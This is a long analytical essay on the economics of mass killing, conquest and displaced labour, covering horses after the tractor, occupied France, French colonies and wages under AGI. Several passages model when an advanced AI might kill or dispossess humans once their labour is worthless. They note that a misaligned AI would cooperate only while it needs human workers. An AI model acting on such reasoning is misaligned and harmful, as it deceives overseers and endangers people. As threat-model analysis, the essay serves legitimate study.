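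Killing can also stay limited without any outside rule, as it did in ancient Sparta. Spartan citizens lived off the farm work of a subject people, the helots, who greatly outnumbered them. The Spartans killed some helots from time to time because they feared a revolt, but if they had killed them all, they would have had to farm for themselves. The helots' labour protected them as a people much more than it protected any one helot whom the Spartans thought dangerous.

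### Civil wars and wars between states

The model concerns groups that share a state, and Esteban and colleagues expect killing to be much less profitable in a war between states. The winner of a civil war has to share a budget with the losers, who have a stronger claim to it the more of them there are. Two countries have no shared budget. Burundians, for example, have no claim on American tax revenue, so the United States would save nothing if there were fewer of them.

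The record since 1960 fits this reasoning. Of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, 50 involved mass killings, while none of the 23 wars between states did. If wars between states had carried the same risk of about one in three, the chance of no mass killings in any of the 23 would have been roughly 1 in 10,000. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) reports that about 93 per cent of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 occurred during wars within states.

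But the contrast depends on which killings are counted and from what year. Esteban and colleagues use a common threshold of 50,000 deaths, which leaves out smaller massacres, and their definition excludes deaths in military action against enemy forces. They mention the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 as an exception, though one that had much in common with a civil war. Starting in 1960 also leaves out the Second World War. Germany's attacks on Poland and the Soviet Union were wars between states, and Germans murdered millions of civilians in the territory they conquered. Anderton and Brauer cite the historian Christopher Browning, who described how the Germans came to see the inhabitants of conquered areas with little industry as "useless eaters", because they needed few of them as workers.

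The German case suggests that a border protects people from this motive for killing only while it holds. When an invader annexes a territory and means to keep it, the inhabitants have a claim to land and food that the invader now regards as its own. Settlers in Tasmania created the same situation without a declaration of war.

### What the statistics support

Esteban and colleagues tested their theory with two sets of data. One followed countries from 1960 to 2007 and compared years with and without mass killings. The other followed ethnic groups to see which became victims. The researchers accounted for whether a country was in a civil war and whether it had had mass killings the year before, since violence tends to continue once it has begun.

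Countries that produced diamonds or had large oil incomes had a higher risk. Ethnic groups were also more likely to become victims if their home region had oil, diamonds or good soil. The result for ethnic groups is more informative than the country result because it links the killing to the places where the wealth is. The soil result is harder to interpret. Killers may want the soil itself, as in the model, but Hoeffler points out that soil also determines how much rural people earn, so the killers may have been after the victims' own wealth.

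Other researchers have found weaker evidence. Hoeffler's survey cites José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol, who found no significant link between natural resource income and genocide from 1960 to 1999, and Marie Besançon, who found some evidence of one. Results for income per head, a rough measure of labour productivity, also conflict. Rudolph Rummel found that income made no significant difference. William Easterly and colleagues, who studied 1820 to 1998, found that the risk of mass killing first rose with income and then fell. Hoeffler concludes that little robust evidence links a country's level of development to its risk of atrocities. Few of these studies can separate cause from effect, since atrocities also make countries poorer.

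Resource money may also lead to killing in a way the model leaves out, by making armies and rebels less dependent on the civilians who often supply their food, recruits, shelter and information. A government with oil revenue, or a rebel group with a foreign sponsor, has less to lose by killing them. Reed Wood found that rebel groups with outside sponsors killed more civilians as they grew stronger, but that income from gemstones or drugs made no difference. In the model, by contrast, groups kill to get the wealth, but both explanations imply that civilians are safer when the people with weapons need them.

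Hoeffler also objects that rebels commit much of the violence against civilians, yet governments are usually the ones able to profit from oil, because extracting it takes international companies that work with governments. In a 2010 review of the research, Esteban and colleagues reported that governments carry out nearly all mass killings and that rebel violence is smaller in scale. Both statements may be right if rebels commit many small atrocities and governments commit the largest ones, in which case the theory would apply best to the largest.

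There is better evidence that killers respond to costs. Anderton and Brauer describe two studies by Yuri Zhukov. In one, based on 2.65 million Soviet arrest records, people who lived far from a railway were less likely to face forced resettlement and more likely to receive another punishment, such as prison. In the other, which covered 80,000 violent events in Africa from 1997 to 2010, governments and rebels attacked civilians more often where dense roads made attacks cheaper to carry out. These findings support the general idea that predation declines as it becomes more expensive, but they don't explain why a government wanted to harm these people.

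### Fear and ideology

Mass killing often leaves the killers worse off, which is hard for any theory based on gain to explain. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) gives several examples. Joseph Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it badly weakened when Germany invaded four years later. The Guatemalan army's massacres of Maya villagers drove many Maya to join the guerrillas the army was fighting. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia provoked a foreign intervention.

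Leader Maynard argues that the killers thought killing would make them safer, and that their ideology led them to think so. He uses "ideology" to mean a political worldview, which need not be utopian or revolutionary. In his account, the most important ideas are extreme versions of ordinary thinking about security. Hardliners portray unarmed people as a threat and as guilty of serious crimes, deny having anything in common with them, and treat killing them as a soldier's duty. They also promise great benefits from the killing and insist that there is no alternative. He argues that leaders without such ideas almost always choose something less extreme in the same circumstances.

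Other research also suggests that security is a motive for mass killing. Benjamin Valentino and colleagues studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was more likely in wars against guerrillas, especially strong ones with wide civilian support. An army that cannot find the guerrillas may attack the people who feed and hide them. This resembles Madley's account of the colonial frontiers. But Valentino's team did not include economic variables, so their results can't show whether fear mattered more than greed.

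People who take part in the same massacre can have different motives. Hoeffler describes a district in north-western Rwanda where a survey made before the 1994 genocide identified only one person as Tutsi, the group the organisers meant to destroy. About 5 per cent of the population still died in the killing, including a number of Hutu. Many of the victims had a reputation as troublemakers or owned more land than their neighbours. The leaders' propaganda had made killing possible, and some people then killed to settle old quarrels or seize land.

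Rwanda also shows that the decency of most people may give little protection. Hoeffler cites an estimate that about 10 per cent of the perpetrators caused 83 per cent of the deaths. In both Rwanda and Bosnia, leaders had trouble getting regular soldiers to kill civilians, so they recruited criminals instead, some straight from prison. If a small minority is enough to carry out mass killing, the decency of other people protects a population only where they are able and willing to stop the killers.

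The economic and ideological accounts are compatible. Resource rents tempt leaders in many countries to kill, but most never do. Ideology may explain which leaders do, and why some kill when they have nothing to gain. The model is therefore more useful for identifying a motive than for predicting massacres.

### Applying the model beyond human groups

The groups in the model share one state, and they win wars through greater numbers rather than better technology. Esteban and colleagues treat driving people out of a country as equivalent to killing them, since both reduce the other group's claim on the country's income. They do not discuss AI.

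A reader can extend the model to AI by setting *b* and *d* near zero, assuming that human labour would be worth little to an advanced AI and that it would lose little in a war against humans. In the example, the limit on rents then falls from 40 to 0, so any valuable resource is a reason to kill. This extension is not a result of the paper, and it keeps the assumption that the weak side has an even chance of winning when the two groups are equal in size, which suits AI badly.

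The result depends on the opposition's chance of winning. Suppose that *b* is 1, *d* is 50 and rents are 1,000, but the opposition has only a 1 per cent chance. War is worth 0.01 × [1,050 + 9 × 1,050] = 105 to it, so a small payment is enough to keep the peace. Its work is worth 450 to the rulers, so they do better by keeping it alive. With an even chance of winning, the opposition would demand 5,250, and the rulers would do better by killing it. In this model, people are in the most danger when they can still threaten to take over. Those who are harmless and of some use are fairly safe, though they may live very badly.

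If human labour were worth nothing and humans had no chance of winning, an AI in the model would neither gain nor lose by killing them. Its choice would depend on factors the model leaves out. It would have a reason to kill them if keeping them alive used up resources or if it had another use for their land, and a reason to spare them if it even slightly preferred that they survive.

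## Horses after the engine, and human labour after AI

The model of mass killing takes the value of a people's labour as given. Whether advanced AI would push that value towards zero is a separate question. Writers on both sides discuss horses, the best-known example of workers that lost nearly all their economic value to a machine.

### How the tractor replaced the horse

For most of the industrial revolution, new machines made horses more useful. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the parallel with human work, begins with the English canals, where a horse towing a barge could move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart. The cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways then cut the number of horse-drawn coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to reach the stations,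 and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The internal combustion engine eventually took over almost everything horses did. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of the tractor in the United States. By the 1959 census, it had fallen 89 per cent, to 2.96 million (USDA, *Horses and Mules*). The table combines these two sources with a government report, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

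| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 3.0 million | 72% | 97% |

The change took forty years partly because early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. Manufacturers removed such limits one at a time. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* dates a shaft that powered towed implements to 1922, a tractor that could cultivate row crops to 1925 and rubber tyres to 1932. As late as 1940, fewer than 5 per cent of farms had a tractor and no animals. But from the mid-1920s, horses usually made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the new pulling power that farmers acquired each year.

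Falling horse and hay prices also kept horses at work. Ford cut the price of its small tractor from $625 to $395 in 1922, but after inflation a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Horses lost value even where tractors were rare. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices had halved in five years because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals.

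Farm accounts from South Dakota show that horses could still compete with tractors on cost in 1930. Hampson and Christophersen (1932), in *Tractor and Horse Power in the Wheat Area of South Dakota*, found that nine horses cost a farm $413 a year, $303 of it for feed and pasture, while a small tractor and two horses cost $613. Horses alone were also cheaper per acre of crops, at $1.19 against $1.60.

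Those sums left out stables and the work of caring for the animals, which mattered a great deal. Government estimates cited by Olmstead and Rhode imply that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 940 million hours a year in the fields and another 760 million in caring for animals. Tractors lowered the price of feed but not of a farmer's time, which may be why farmers still replaced their horses when hay was cheap. Tractors were also faster, ploughing 100 acres in 111 hours when five horses pulling the same plough took 166.

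Horses also took up land. Each needed about three acres of crops a year, and in 1915 American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers used the freed land to feed people and livestock. A horse that no longer did enough work to justify its feed was therefore taking up land that could be used for something else, much as sheep farmers thought the Tasmanians were.

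For decades, the number of horses fell mainly because breeders produced fewer foals, though writers on AI often speak of horses going to the glue factory. Olmstead and Rhode found that when the price of a grown horse fell by a lasting 10 per cent relative to the cost of raising one, breeders cut the ratio of foals to all horses by about 7 to 9 per cent. Around 1930 they were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to keep numbers steady. Many farmers kept their old animals, partly out of affection, but that affection did not lead them to breed more. In 1940 federally inspected slaughterhouses killed only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. By 1956, according to Csorba, the share was 49 per cent, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

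People as a whole gained when engines replaced horses. Steckel and White estimate in *Engines of Growth* (2012) that farm mechanisation was worth 8 per cent of American national output in 1954. It also pushed more than eight million people off the farms, and they found work in factories and services. The tractor could do nearly all of a horse's work but only some of a person's. AGI could by definition replace people across most of the economy, so displaced workers would have far fewer other jobs to move into.

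### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

If a machine does a job for $1 an hour, no employer will pay a person $2 an hour for the same work, even if the person needs that much to live. The person could get the job by offering to work for 90 cents an hour, but that wouldn't be enough to survive on.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example where the horse does have a comparative advantage, in ploughing. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton carried five miles, say), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough.

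Suppose the farmer has three acres to plough each day and rents out any spare capacity for haulage. Working alone, the tractor ploughs for three-fifths of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles of haulage a day. In the South Dakota accounts a horse cost about $46 a year, or 13 cents a day, so it is worth keeping only if haulage pays more than about 1.3 cents per ton-mile, even though its comparative advantage is the same whatever haulage pays.

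The theory therefore identifies the best use for a worker but doesn't show that this use pays enough. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise concludes that no law of economics ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

### Where people differ from horses

Horses owned nothing and could not refuse to work, but people can own land, houses and shares. Someone with enough property can live on the income from it even if wages fall below the cost of living, as long as nobody takes the property by force. Automation would probably make much of that property more valuable, but many people own little besides their ability to work.

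Unlike horses, people without property could still vote for governments that tax the owners of AI and support everyone else. But this protects them only if the AI or its owners obey the government. People can also retrain, which served the farm workers of the 1950s well, but retraining helps only while there is work that AI cannot do more cheaply.

The comparison with horses is less comforting because people decide for themselves whether to have children. Farmers reduced the number of horses by breeding fewer of them, and most of the existing animals could live out their lives. If demand for human labour fell, billions of people would still be alive and in need of food. An owner of AI who wanted their land would have to support them, move them or let them die.

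Some horses stayed in use because people specifically wanted a horse. A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million horses and other equines in the United States, almost all kept for recreation. That was about a fifth of the number on farms in 1918. People may likewise keep paying for human actors, athletes and companions because they want a human. A comment below *Learning (more) from horse employment history* jokingly compares the Amish, from a horse's point of view, to a superintelligence with good values. The Amish still work horses because their religion limits their use of tractors, not because of how productive the horses are.

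### Ants and the ability to bargain

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks the usual explanation, that ants have nothing people want and that people could take anything they did want, is broadly wrong. Ants could do plenty of useful things, and the main obstacle to trade is that nobody can tell them what is wanted or agree on a price with them. Humans and an AI could talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle.

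Grace's argument weakens the ant analogy, but it does not establish that an AI would want to trade. Ants have trouble communicating partly because their thinking is limited, and a superintelligence might find human thinking too limited for the work it wanted done. Horses are also a better test than ants. Farmers could communicate with them well enough to plough a field, which made them useful, but people owned horses rather than trading with them. Being able to talk would not have saved horses from the tractor, because they still could not have worked for less than the food they needed.

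### Scarce computing power

The best-known argument that human work would keep its value comes from the economics writer Noah Smith, who first published it in 2024. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a repost with clarifications, Smith (2026) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. But running AI takes computing power, which will always be limited, so using it for one task means giving up another. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost.

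In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing power as a doctor would therefore give up $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human, who has no more valuable use for the hour. If AI also made society enormously rich, patients might pay that doctor very well.

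This argument depends on computing power staying expensive. Suppose there were so much of it that all the engineering was done, and the next best use of the computing power behind an hour of AI work was worth only $50. If it takes five hours of human work to replace that hour, a person could charge at most $10 an hour. This could happen even as society grows richer and demands more of everything, because the total value of what AI produces can grow while the value of the last unit of computing power falls. The price of a calculation has fallen since the 1960s, even though computers have become far more valuable to the economy. Smith argues that rising demand would prevent this by raising the opportunity cost of computing power without limit, but rising demand doesn't guarantee that.

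*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's original essay, objects that an employer who hires a person gives up more than the wage. An AI might finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. A human driver who is less careful than an AI also puts the van and its cargo at greater risk. Nearly all work uses valuable things such as vehicles, buildings and materials, and if AI can make better use of them, an employer may not want to hand them even to a person who works for nothing. One reader answers that AI would be too expensive for such jobs because it could be researching fusion instead. This answer, too, depends on computing power remaining scarce.

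Smith sees a danger in competition for resources that humans and AI both need. In his account, horses lost out because city land and human attention had more profitable uses. The owners of AI might likewise bid up the price of energy and land until other people could not afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI or limiting data centres. As the reply points out, this makes his economic case for human survival depend on politics. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists the possibility that AI will demand ownership as a separate worry.

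### A model of falling wages

The author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketches a small model in the discussion below the essay. It makes clear what has to be true for wages to fall. People working with machines produce

*H* × *L*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3),

where *L* is the number of workers, *K* is the number of machines they use and *H* measures how good the technology for human work is. Machines can also work without people, and then each produces *R*. Owners divide their machines between the two uses so that one more machine would earn the same in either.

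When automatic production improves, *R* rises and owners move machines away from human workers. Each worker then has less equipment and produces less. Wages are proportional to *H*^1.5 ÷ *R*^0.5, so if *R* quadruples while *H* stays the same, wages halve. To keep wages steady, the technology for human work must improve about a third as fast as automation does.

| Yearly growth in *H* | Yearly growth in *R* | Yearly change in wages | Years until wages halve |
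|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | +1.5% | never |
| 2% | 6% | about 0 | never |
| 2% | 10% | −1.8% | 39 |
| 2% | 30% | −9.7% | 7 |

Wages fall in the last two rows even though the technology that people work with keeps getting better. The model measures wages in goods, so the fall already accounts for goods getting cheaper. Total output grows quickly enough that a modest tax on the owners could support everyone, but the model doesn't cover whether anyone would collect it.

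The result depends on owners being able to switch machines freely between the two uses, and on automatic production never running short of people, land or fuel. Smith would reject the first assumption, since a hairdresser has no use for an AI chip. But over a few years investors can build data centres instead of workshops, which has much the same effect. The model also leaves out services that people want only from other people. If rich people spend a growing share of their money on those services, wages could rise even if everything else were automated. An AI that controlled the wealth itself would not add to this demand unless it also wanted services from people.

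### How far AI might replace workers

Economists disagree about how far AI will replace workers. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay on countries without a leading AI company, Leicht notes that some economists predict a widespread loss of economic power, but sees just as much evidence that the labour market will rearrange itself. The industrial revolution produced machines that could do much of what people then called work, and people still have work to do.

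The record of horses looked just as reassuring in 1900, since their numbers in England had grown throughout a century of new machines. The limits of early tractors were also a poor guide to whether farmers would need horses in 1950. In the discussion below *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the author warns against the same mistake with AI, because its limits at any one time do not rule out the total replacement of human labour later.

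Automating nursing, plumbing and other physical work would also require good robots, so AI might replace desk workers well before it replaced people who work with their hands.

### While AI still needs people

For now, AI cannot keep itself running. Data centres need electricity, new chips and people to do repairs. Leicht lists some of the hardest inputs to replace, including the Dutch firm ASML's machines for printing chips, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chip manufacturing. Turning designs for new robots or medicines into products also takes factories. An AI that wiped out humanity at this stage would soon lose the power and spare parts it depended on.

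This protects people much as skill at trapping beaver once protected Native hunters, and it has similar weaknesses. An AI would need only some people, such as engineers, electricians and those who feed them. It could also force them to work instead of paying them, as the Germans did with Herero prisoners. Both the AI and the companies that build it would have reasons to reduce its dependence on human workers, just as tractor makers kept developing machines for the jobs that still needed a horse. Leicht warns countries controlling such bottlenecks that none of these advantages is permanent.

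How long AI will need human workers depends mainly on how quickly robots improve and how quickly anyone can build factories that run without people. Until then, good behaviour by AI is weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects, would have the same reason to cooperate as a friendly one for as long as it needed human technicians. People also have the most to offer in a bargain with AI while it still needs their work. Such a bargain would face a commitment problem, because the AI would need people less every year and so have less reason to keep its side.

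### Poor countries after automation

Poor countries could face the same loss of usefulness well before anyone built a misaligned AI. *We may miss the sweatshops*, a 2026 essay in The Argument, raises a concern about the path countries have taken out of poverty. Like Britain, almost every country that industrialised later started with textiles, which need simple machines and many workers. Poor countries sold clothes to rich ones because their labour was cheap. Nobody buys socks to feel connected to the person who made them, so once robots can make socks more cheaply, the whole market will go to robots.

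Wages might fall even before robots arrive, as horse prices did in southern states that had hardly any tractors. But if AI replaces office work long before it replaces physical work, skilled labour will become cheap while garment workers and miners remain hard to replace. The wage gap between them and accountants in rich countries could then narrow somewhat, though most of the profit from AI would still go to the owners of AI.

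The Argument expects that rich democracies could support their own displaced workers through taxes and welfare, since those workers vote. Foreigners don't vote in those countries, and rich countries have rarely made large, lasting transfers to poor ones. The main economic case for admitting immigrants would also disappear if employers no longer wanted more workers. Cheap AI might still help poor countries by providing medical advice, teaching and technical expertise that they now have to import. Leicht, writing mainly about countries with advanced economies but no leading AI company, warns that they could keep growing at about their present pace and still fall far behind. Most of the poorest countries also have nothing like Taiwan's chip factories to bargain with.

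Poor countries would still have land, oil and minerals. If machines can extract these without local workers, whoever controls the government can sell the rights and keep the money. The Argument predicts coups and perhaps mass killing in such places. Esteban and colleagues' model implies something similar when labour loses its value but resource rents do not.

The effect on invasion from abroad is harder to judge. If people in a poor country no longer made anything rich countries wanted, rich countries would lose less trade by attacking it. Occupation would also be easier to profit from if automated mines could run without the population's cooperation, which removes part of the reason seizing Mexico would be unprofitable. But many very poor countries already sell little to rich ones, and rich countries have still not invaded them for their minerals. Trade therefore cannot be all that protects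 these countries, and losing it would add little to their risk of invasion unless automation also made conquest much cheaper.

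## What occupiers earned in wartime France and in the colonies

Germany took a large part of what France produced during the occupation of 1940 to 1944. France had an industrial economy nearly as powerful as Germany's and a higher output per head. This case is hard to reconcile with the claim that predation is unprofitable, which rests largely on the difficulty of making a conquered people work for the conqueror.

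### How Germany made France pay

Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. A French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain moved to Vichy, in the part of the country that Germany did not yet occupy, and kept control of economic policy. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how Germany collected money through that government. Germany charged France for the costs of occupation, at first 400 million francs a day. French negotiators protested that this was enough for the Germans to buy the whole country. Germany cut the charge to 300 million in May 1941, when it was receiving more than it could spend. It raised the charge to 500 million in December 1942, after the invasion of the Soviet Union had failed to bring a quick victory.

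After some looting in the first months, the Germans mostly bought what they wanted. The Bank of France credited France's payments to a German account, and the Germans spent the francs on French goods. A French finance official later wrote that the Germans had always paid correctly, with money they had stolen from the French. The Germans had also fixed an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by 50 per cent or more, which made French goods cheap for them. The French government had to stop all this new money from driving up prices, so it froze wages, rationed goods, raised taxes and pressed the banks to buy its bonds.

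| Year | Payments to Germany (billions of francs) | Share of French output |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the payments totalled 111 per cent of France's 1939 output. This total excludes property that the Germans seized without compensation. Occhino and colleagues cite an estimate that the occupied countries together gave Germany revenue equal to 40 per cent of what it raised from its own taxes, and that 42 per cent of this revenue came from France. France's contribution was therefore equal to about a sixth of Germany's own tax revenue.

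French output fell sharply. Tax revenue stayed almost constant in real terms but rose from 14 per cent of output in 1939 to 25 per cent in 1943, which implies that output had fallen by about 44 per cent. The true fall was smaller, because the black market hid some production. On these figures, for every 100 francs' worth of goods France made before the war, about 44 were no longer made by 1943, Germany took 31 and the French kept 25. The occupation therefore destroyed more than it delivered to Germany. That would have deterred the Germans only if they had cared about French losses or if their takings had not covered their own costs.

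Germany's costs were low because French officials did most of the work of running the country. They cooperated partly because they expected direct German rule to be worse, and partly because they expected Germany to dominate Europe after the war and wanted France to have a place in the new order. Germany charged France far more than the occupation cost, so the garrison must have cost well under 400 million francs a day.

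The Germans also took people to work in Germany, but this was harder than taking what they produced at home. By the autumn of 1943 about 1.4 million French prisoners of war and civilians were working there, roughly a tenth of the French labour force. German surveys usually put their productivity at 80 to 100 per cent of a German worker's. But Albert Speer, the munitions minister, saw that factories in France could not produce more while they were losing their workers, and he got some plants exempted from the labour draft. Compulsory labour service also drove many Frenchmen into the resistance.

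### Whether the French case is typical

The political scientist Peter Liberman wrote the best-known defence of the view that conquest can be profitable, *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He studied occupations of industrial societies by Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, and by the Allies after the First World War. He concluded that a ruthless invader can suppress opposition and force the defeated to collaborate. Rich countries have more to take, and their people are in some ways easier to coerce. A farmer may be able to live off the land without the occupier's permission, but a city worker who loses a wage or a ration card soon goes hungry.

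Liberman counts only what the occupier earns after winning. He leaves out the cost of the war and any punishment by other states, and accepts that conquest usually does not pay once these are included. Germany profited from occupying France but still lost the war. His answer still helps in judging a much stronger AI, because such an AI might win easily and face no punishment from other states.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objects to Liberman's choice of cases. An occupier can exploit only the countries it has conquered, and a population that gives in quickly to an invasion may also give in quickly to an occupation. If Germany had conquered Britain, it might have found the British much harder to exploit than the French. Liberman also found two occupations that did not pay well, Belgium in the First World War and the first phase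 of the French occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, and attributed both to a lack of ruthlessness. That may be right, but the argument is circular unless we can measure ruthlessness independently of what the occupier earned.

The Soviet empire in Eastern Europe fits Liberman's theory worst. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but little from the other countries. Brooks cites an estimate that the whole empire cost as much as 3 per cent of Soviet output in 1980, and that 64 per cent of the money went to Eastern Europe. On that estimate, the Soviet Union was spending nearly 2 per cent of its output on countries its troops had held for 35 years. In 1988 a report that put the yearly subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion shocked the Soviet premier. East European workers seldom went on strike, but perhaps only because of the subsidies and the troops.

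Brooks mainly argues that production has changed. Firms now spread their work over many countries. Nike, for example, kept its management and research in Oregon and did all its manufacturing abroad, so an invader of either place would have captured only part of the business. In the most advanced economies, much of the wealth also depends on what people know, and some of the most skilled would flee an invasion. An invader could still ship machines home, but the machines would be worth much less without the workers trained to run them.

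Innovation would also suffer, because investors fund risky new products only if they expect to keep the profits, and a conqueror cannot credibly promise not to confiscate them. The conqueror would have to supply the money itself, leaving less for its own economy.

Brooks does not think any one of these arguments is decisive, and he applies them only to the most advanced countries. Most of them describe losses that build up over years. Germany depleted the French economy quickly because it wanted weapons and food for a war it was already fighting, and a modern occupier with equally urgent needs might not care about losing innovation. His arguments apply better to an invader that wants to grow rich over decades.

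### What the French empire cost

Poor territories had less to take, but for a long time they were cheap to hold. Huillery (2014), in *The Black Man's Burden*, found that France spent 0.29 per cent of its annual public budget on French West Africa, of which 0.24 percentage points went to the military and central administration and 0.05 to development. French taxpayers supplied about 2 per cent of the colony's public revenue, so West Africans paid for most of their own government.

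The historian Jacques Marseille argued in 1984 that the empire was a heavy burden on France. Most French colonies imported more than they exported, and he inferred that France covered the difference with large sums in aid and investment. *Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024) checked this against budgets and loan records for colonies that had about 75 million inhabitants in 1937. It found that French military spending in the colonies, including soldiers' pay, covered most of the difference. From 1833 to 1962 the empire cost France about 1.3 per cent of its output, and 82 per cent of that was military. Development aid came to 0.2 per cent of output.

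Indochina cost France almost nothing apart from the wars to conquer and keep it. For most of the colonial period it paid more into the French budget than it received in civil subsidies.

France's earnings from its colonies are harder to establish. Cogneau and colleagues do not give a full account of costs and benefits, and the land that settlers seized in Algeria was never recorded as a payment to France. But they cite estimates for 1925 that show how much settlers and officials gained. In French North Africa, Europeans made up 9 per cent of the population and received 49 per cent of the income. In Indochina, they made up 0.1 per cent and received 9 per cent.

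As in Tasmania, the people who gained often did not pay for it. The English writer John Hobson argued in 1902 that the British Empire let the upper class invest abroad at the expense of workers at home. Historians who have tried to measure the empire's burden on British taxpayers before 1914 disagree about how heavy it was. But an empire can last a long time without being profitable for the country as a whole if the losses are small and thinly spread and the people who profit have influence.

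### What armed resistance added

The cost of France's empire rose steeply when its subjects fought back. Before 1940 the empire's military cost averaged about 0.5 per cent of French output and never reached 1 per cent. From 1946 to 1962, during the wars of independence in Indochina and then Algeria, it averaged 2.55 per cent and at times reached 4 per cent. At the height of the fighting, the French central government spent one franc in eight on its colonial armies. Resistance also raised civil spending, because France began to invest more in the colonies in the hope of keeping their people loyal.

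Algeria shows the change most clearly. Between the world wars it accounted for about a quarter of what France spent on the empire, in line with its share of colonial output. Over the whole period it accounted for half of that spending, mostly because of the war of independence. Wars in Africa similarly pushed Portugal's military spending on its empire to 3.5 per cent of the country's output between 1960 and 1974, after which it too gave up its colonies.

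These figures cover only public money, not the deaths or the burden on the colonised peoples, who also had to supply many of the soldiers. Even so, they help explain why a government would stop fighting for territories that had once cost it little.

Resistance cannot be the whole explanation. Outside Algeria and Indochina, the empire cost France about 0.7 per cent of its output after the war. France could easily have afforded this, yet it let most of those colonies go without a long war. It may have expected that keeping them would lead to more wars like Algeria's. The growing norm against conquest also made colonies harder to justify to other countries.

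Economic growth had meanwhile made colonies less attractive. As a country develops, it earns more from skilled work and invested capital and less from land and raw materials, which it can usually buy for less than it would cost to seize and guard them. Garrisons also become more expensive, because wages rise and each soldier could be working at home instead. If a territory yields 1,000 a year and takes 500 people to hold, then holding it becomes a loss once each of them could produce more than 2 a year at home.

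| | One person's output at home | People needed | Cost of holding the territory | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Output at home triples | 3 | 500 | 1,500 | −500 |
| Each soldier can also do the work of four | 3 | 125 | 375 | 625 |

In the second row the occupier should withdraw, even though its subjects are no better armed than before. In the third, better military technology has made the territory worth holding again. Growth therefore discourages conquest only if civilian technology improves faster than the technology of conquest and control. Most investment in innovation has been civilian since at least 1950, which may be why rich countries have behaved like the occupier in the second row. The survival of small, oil-rich countries is harder to explain this way, because their wealth is easy to extract and a few thousand soldiers might be enough to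 guard it.

### Ruling people and killing them

Germany defeated the French army in six weeks, and France had little trouble conquering most of its colonies, but ruling people who fought back became expensive. For as long as an occupier wants their taxes or labour, it has to find the fighters among them, keep the railways running and persuade enough local officials to cooperate.

An attacker that wants only the land can avoid most of these costs by killing the inhabitants or driving them out. In California, the state paid about $33 for each Yuki man Jarboe's militia admitted killing, and it paid only once. France never tried to exterminate the Algerians, though it had far more powerful weapons than Jarboe's men. Expense doesn't explain that restraint well, because mass killing would probably have been cheaper than eight years of war.

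Germany kept the French alive to collect payments from them, but meant to destroy other conquered populations for their land. The Wilson Quarterly (2008), summarising a later version of the study by Occhino and colleagues, reports their view that the French payments were probably the most an occupier can extract while leaving a state intact. It adds that Germany exploited the conquered Slavic countries more ruthlessly, but that Hitler planned to eradicate them.

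The cost of predation is therefore a much better explanation of why rich countries no longer conquer poor ones than of why they do not exterminate them. The expected loss from governing Burundi would deter an invader who planned to rule its people, but not one who wanted the country empty.

### Stealing property after AGI

In its example of the United States and Mexico, *AGI & War* relies on the high cost of controlling people, then argues that AGI would make that cost irrelevant. Suppose workers earn 60% of the value of what Mexico produces and the owners of land, minerals and machines earn the other 40%. An invader who killed the population would immediately lose the workers' share, and would also lose much of the owners' share, since mines and factories earn little without anyone to run them.

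Once AGI can do the same work as people, wages fall to the cost of running the AGI, and almost all of people's remaining income comes from property. The invader can then take nearly everything of value without keeping anyone alive. In the post's example, the United States annexes Mexico, kills Mexico's people, destroys its AGIs, and replaces them all with copies of American AGIs.

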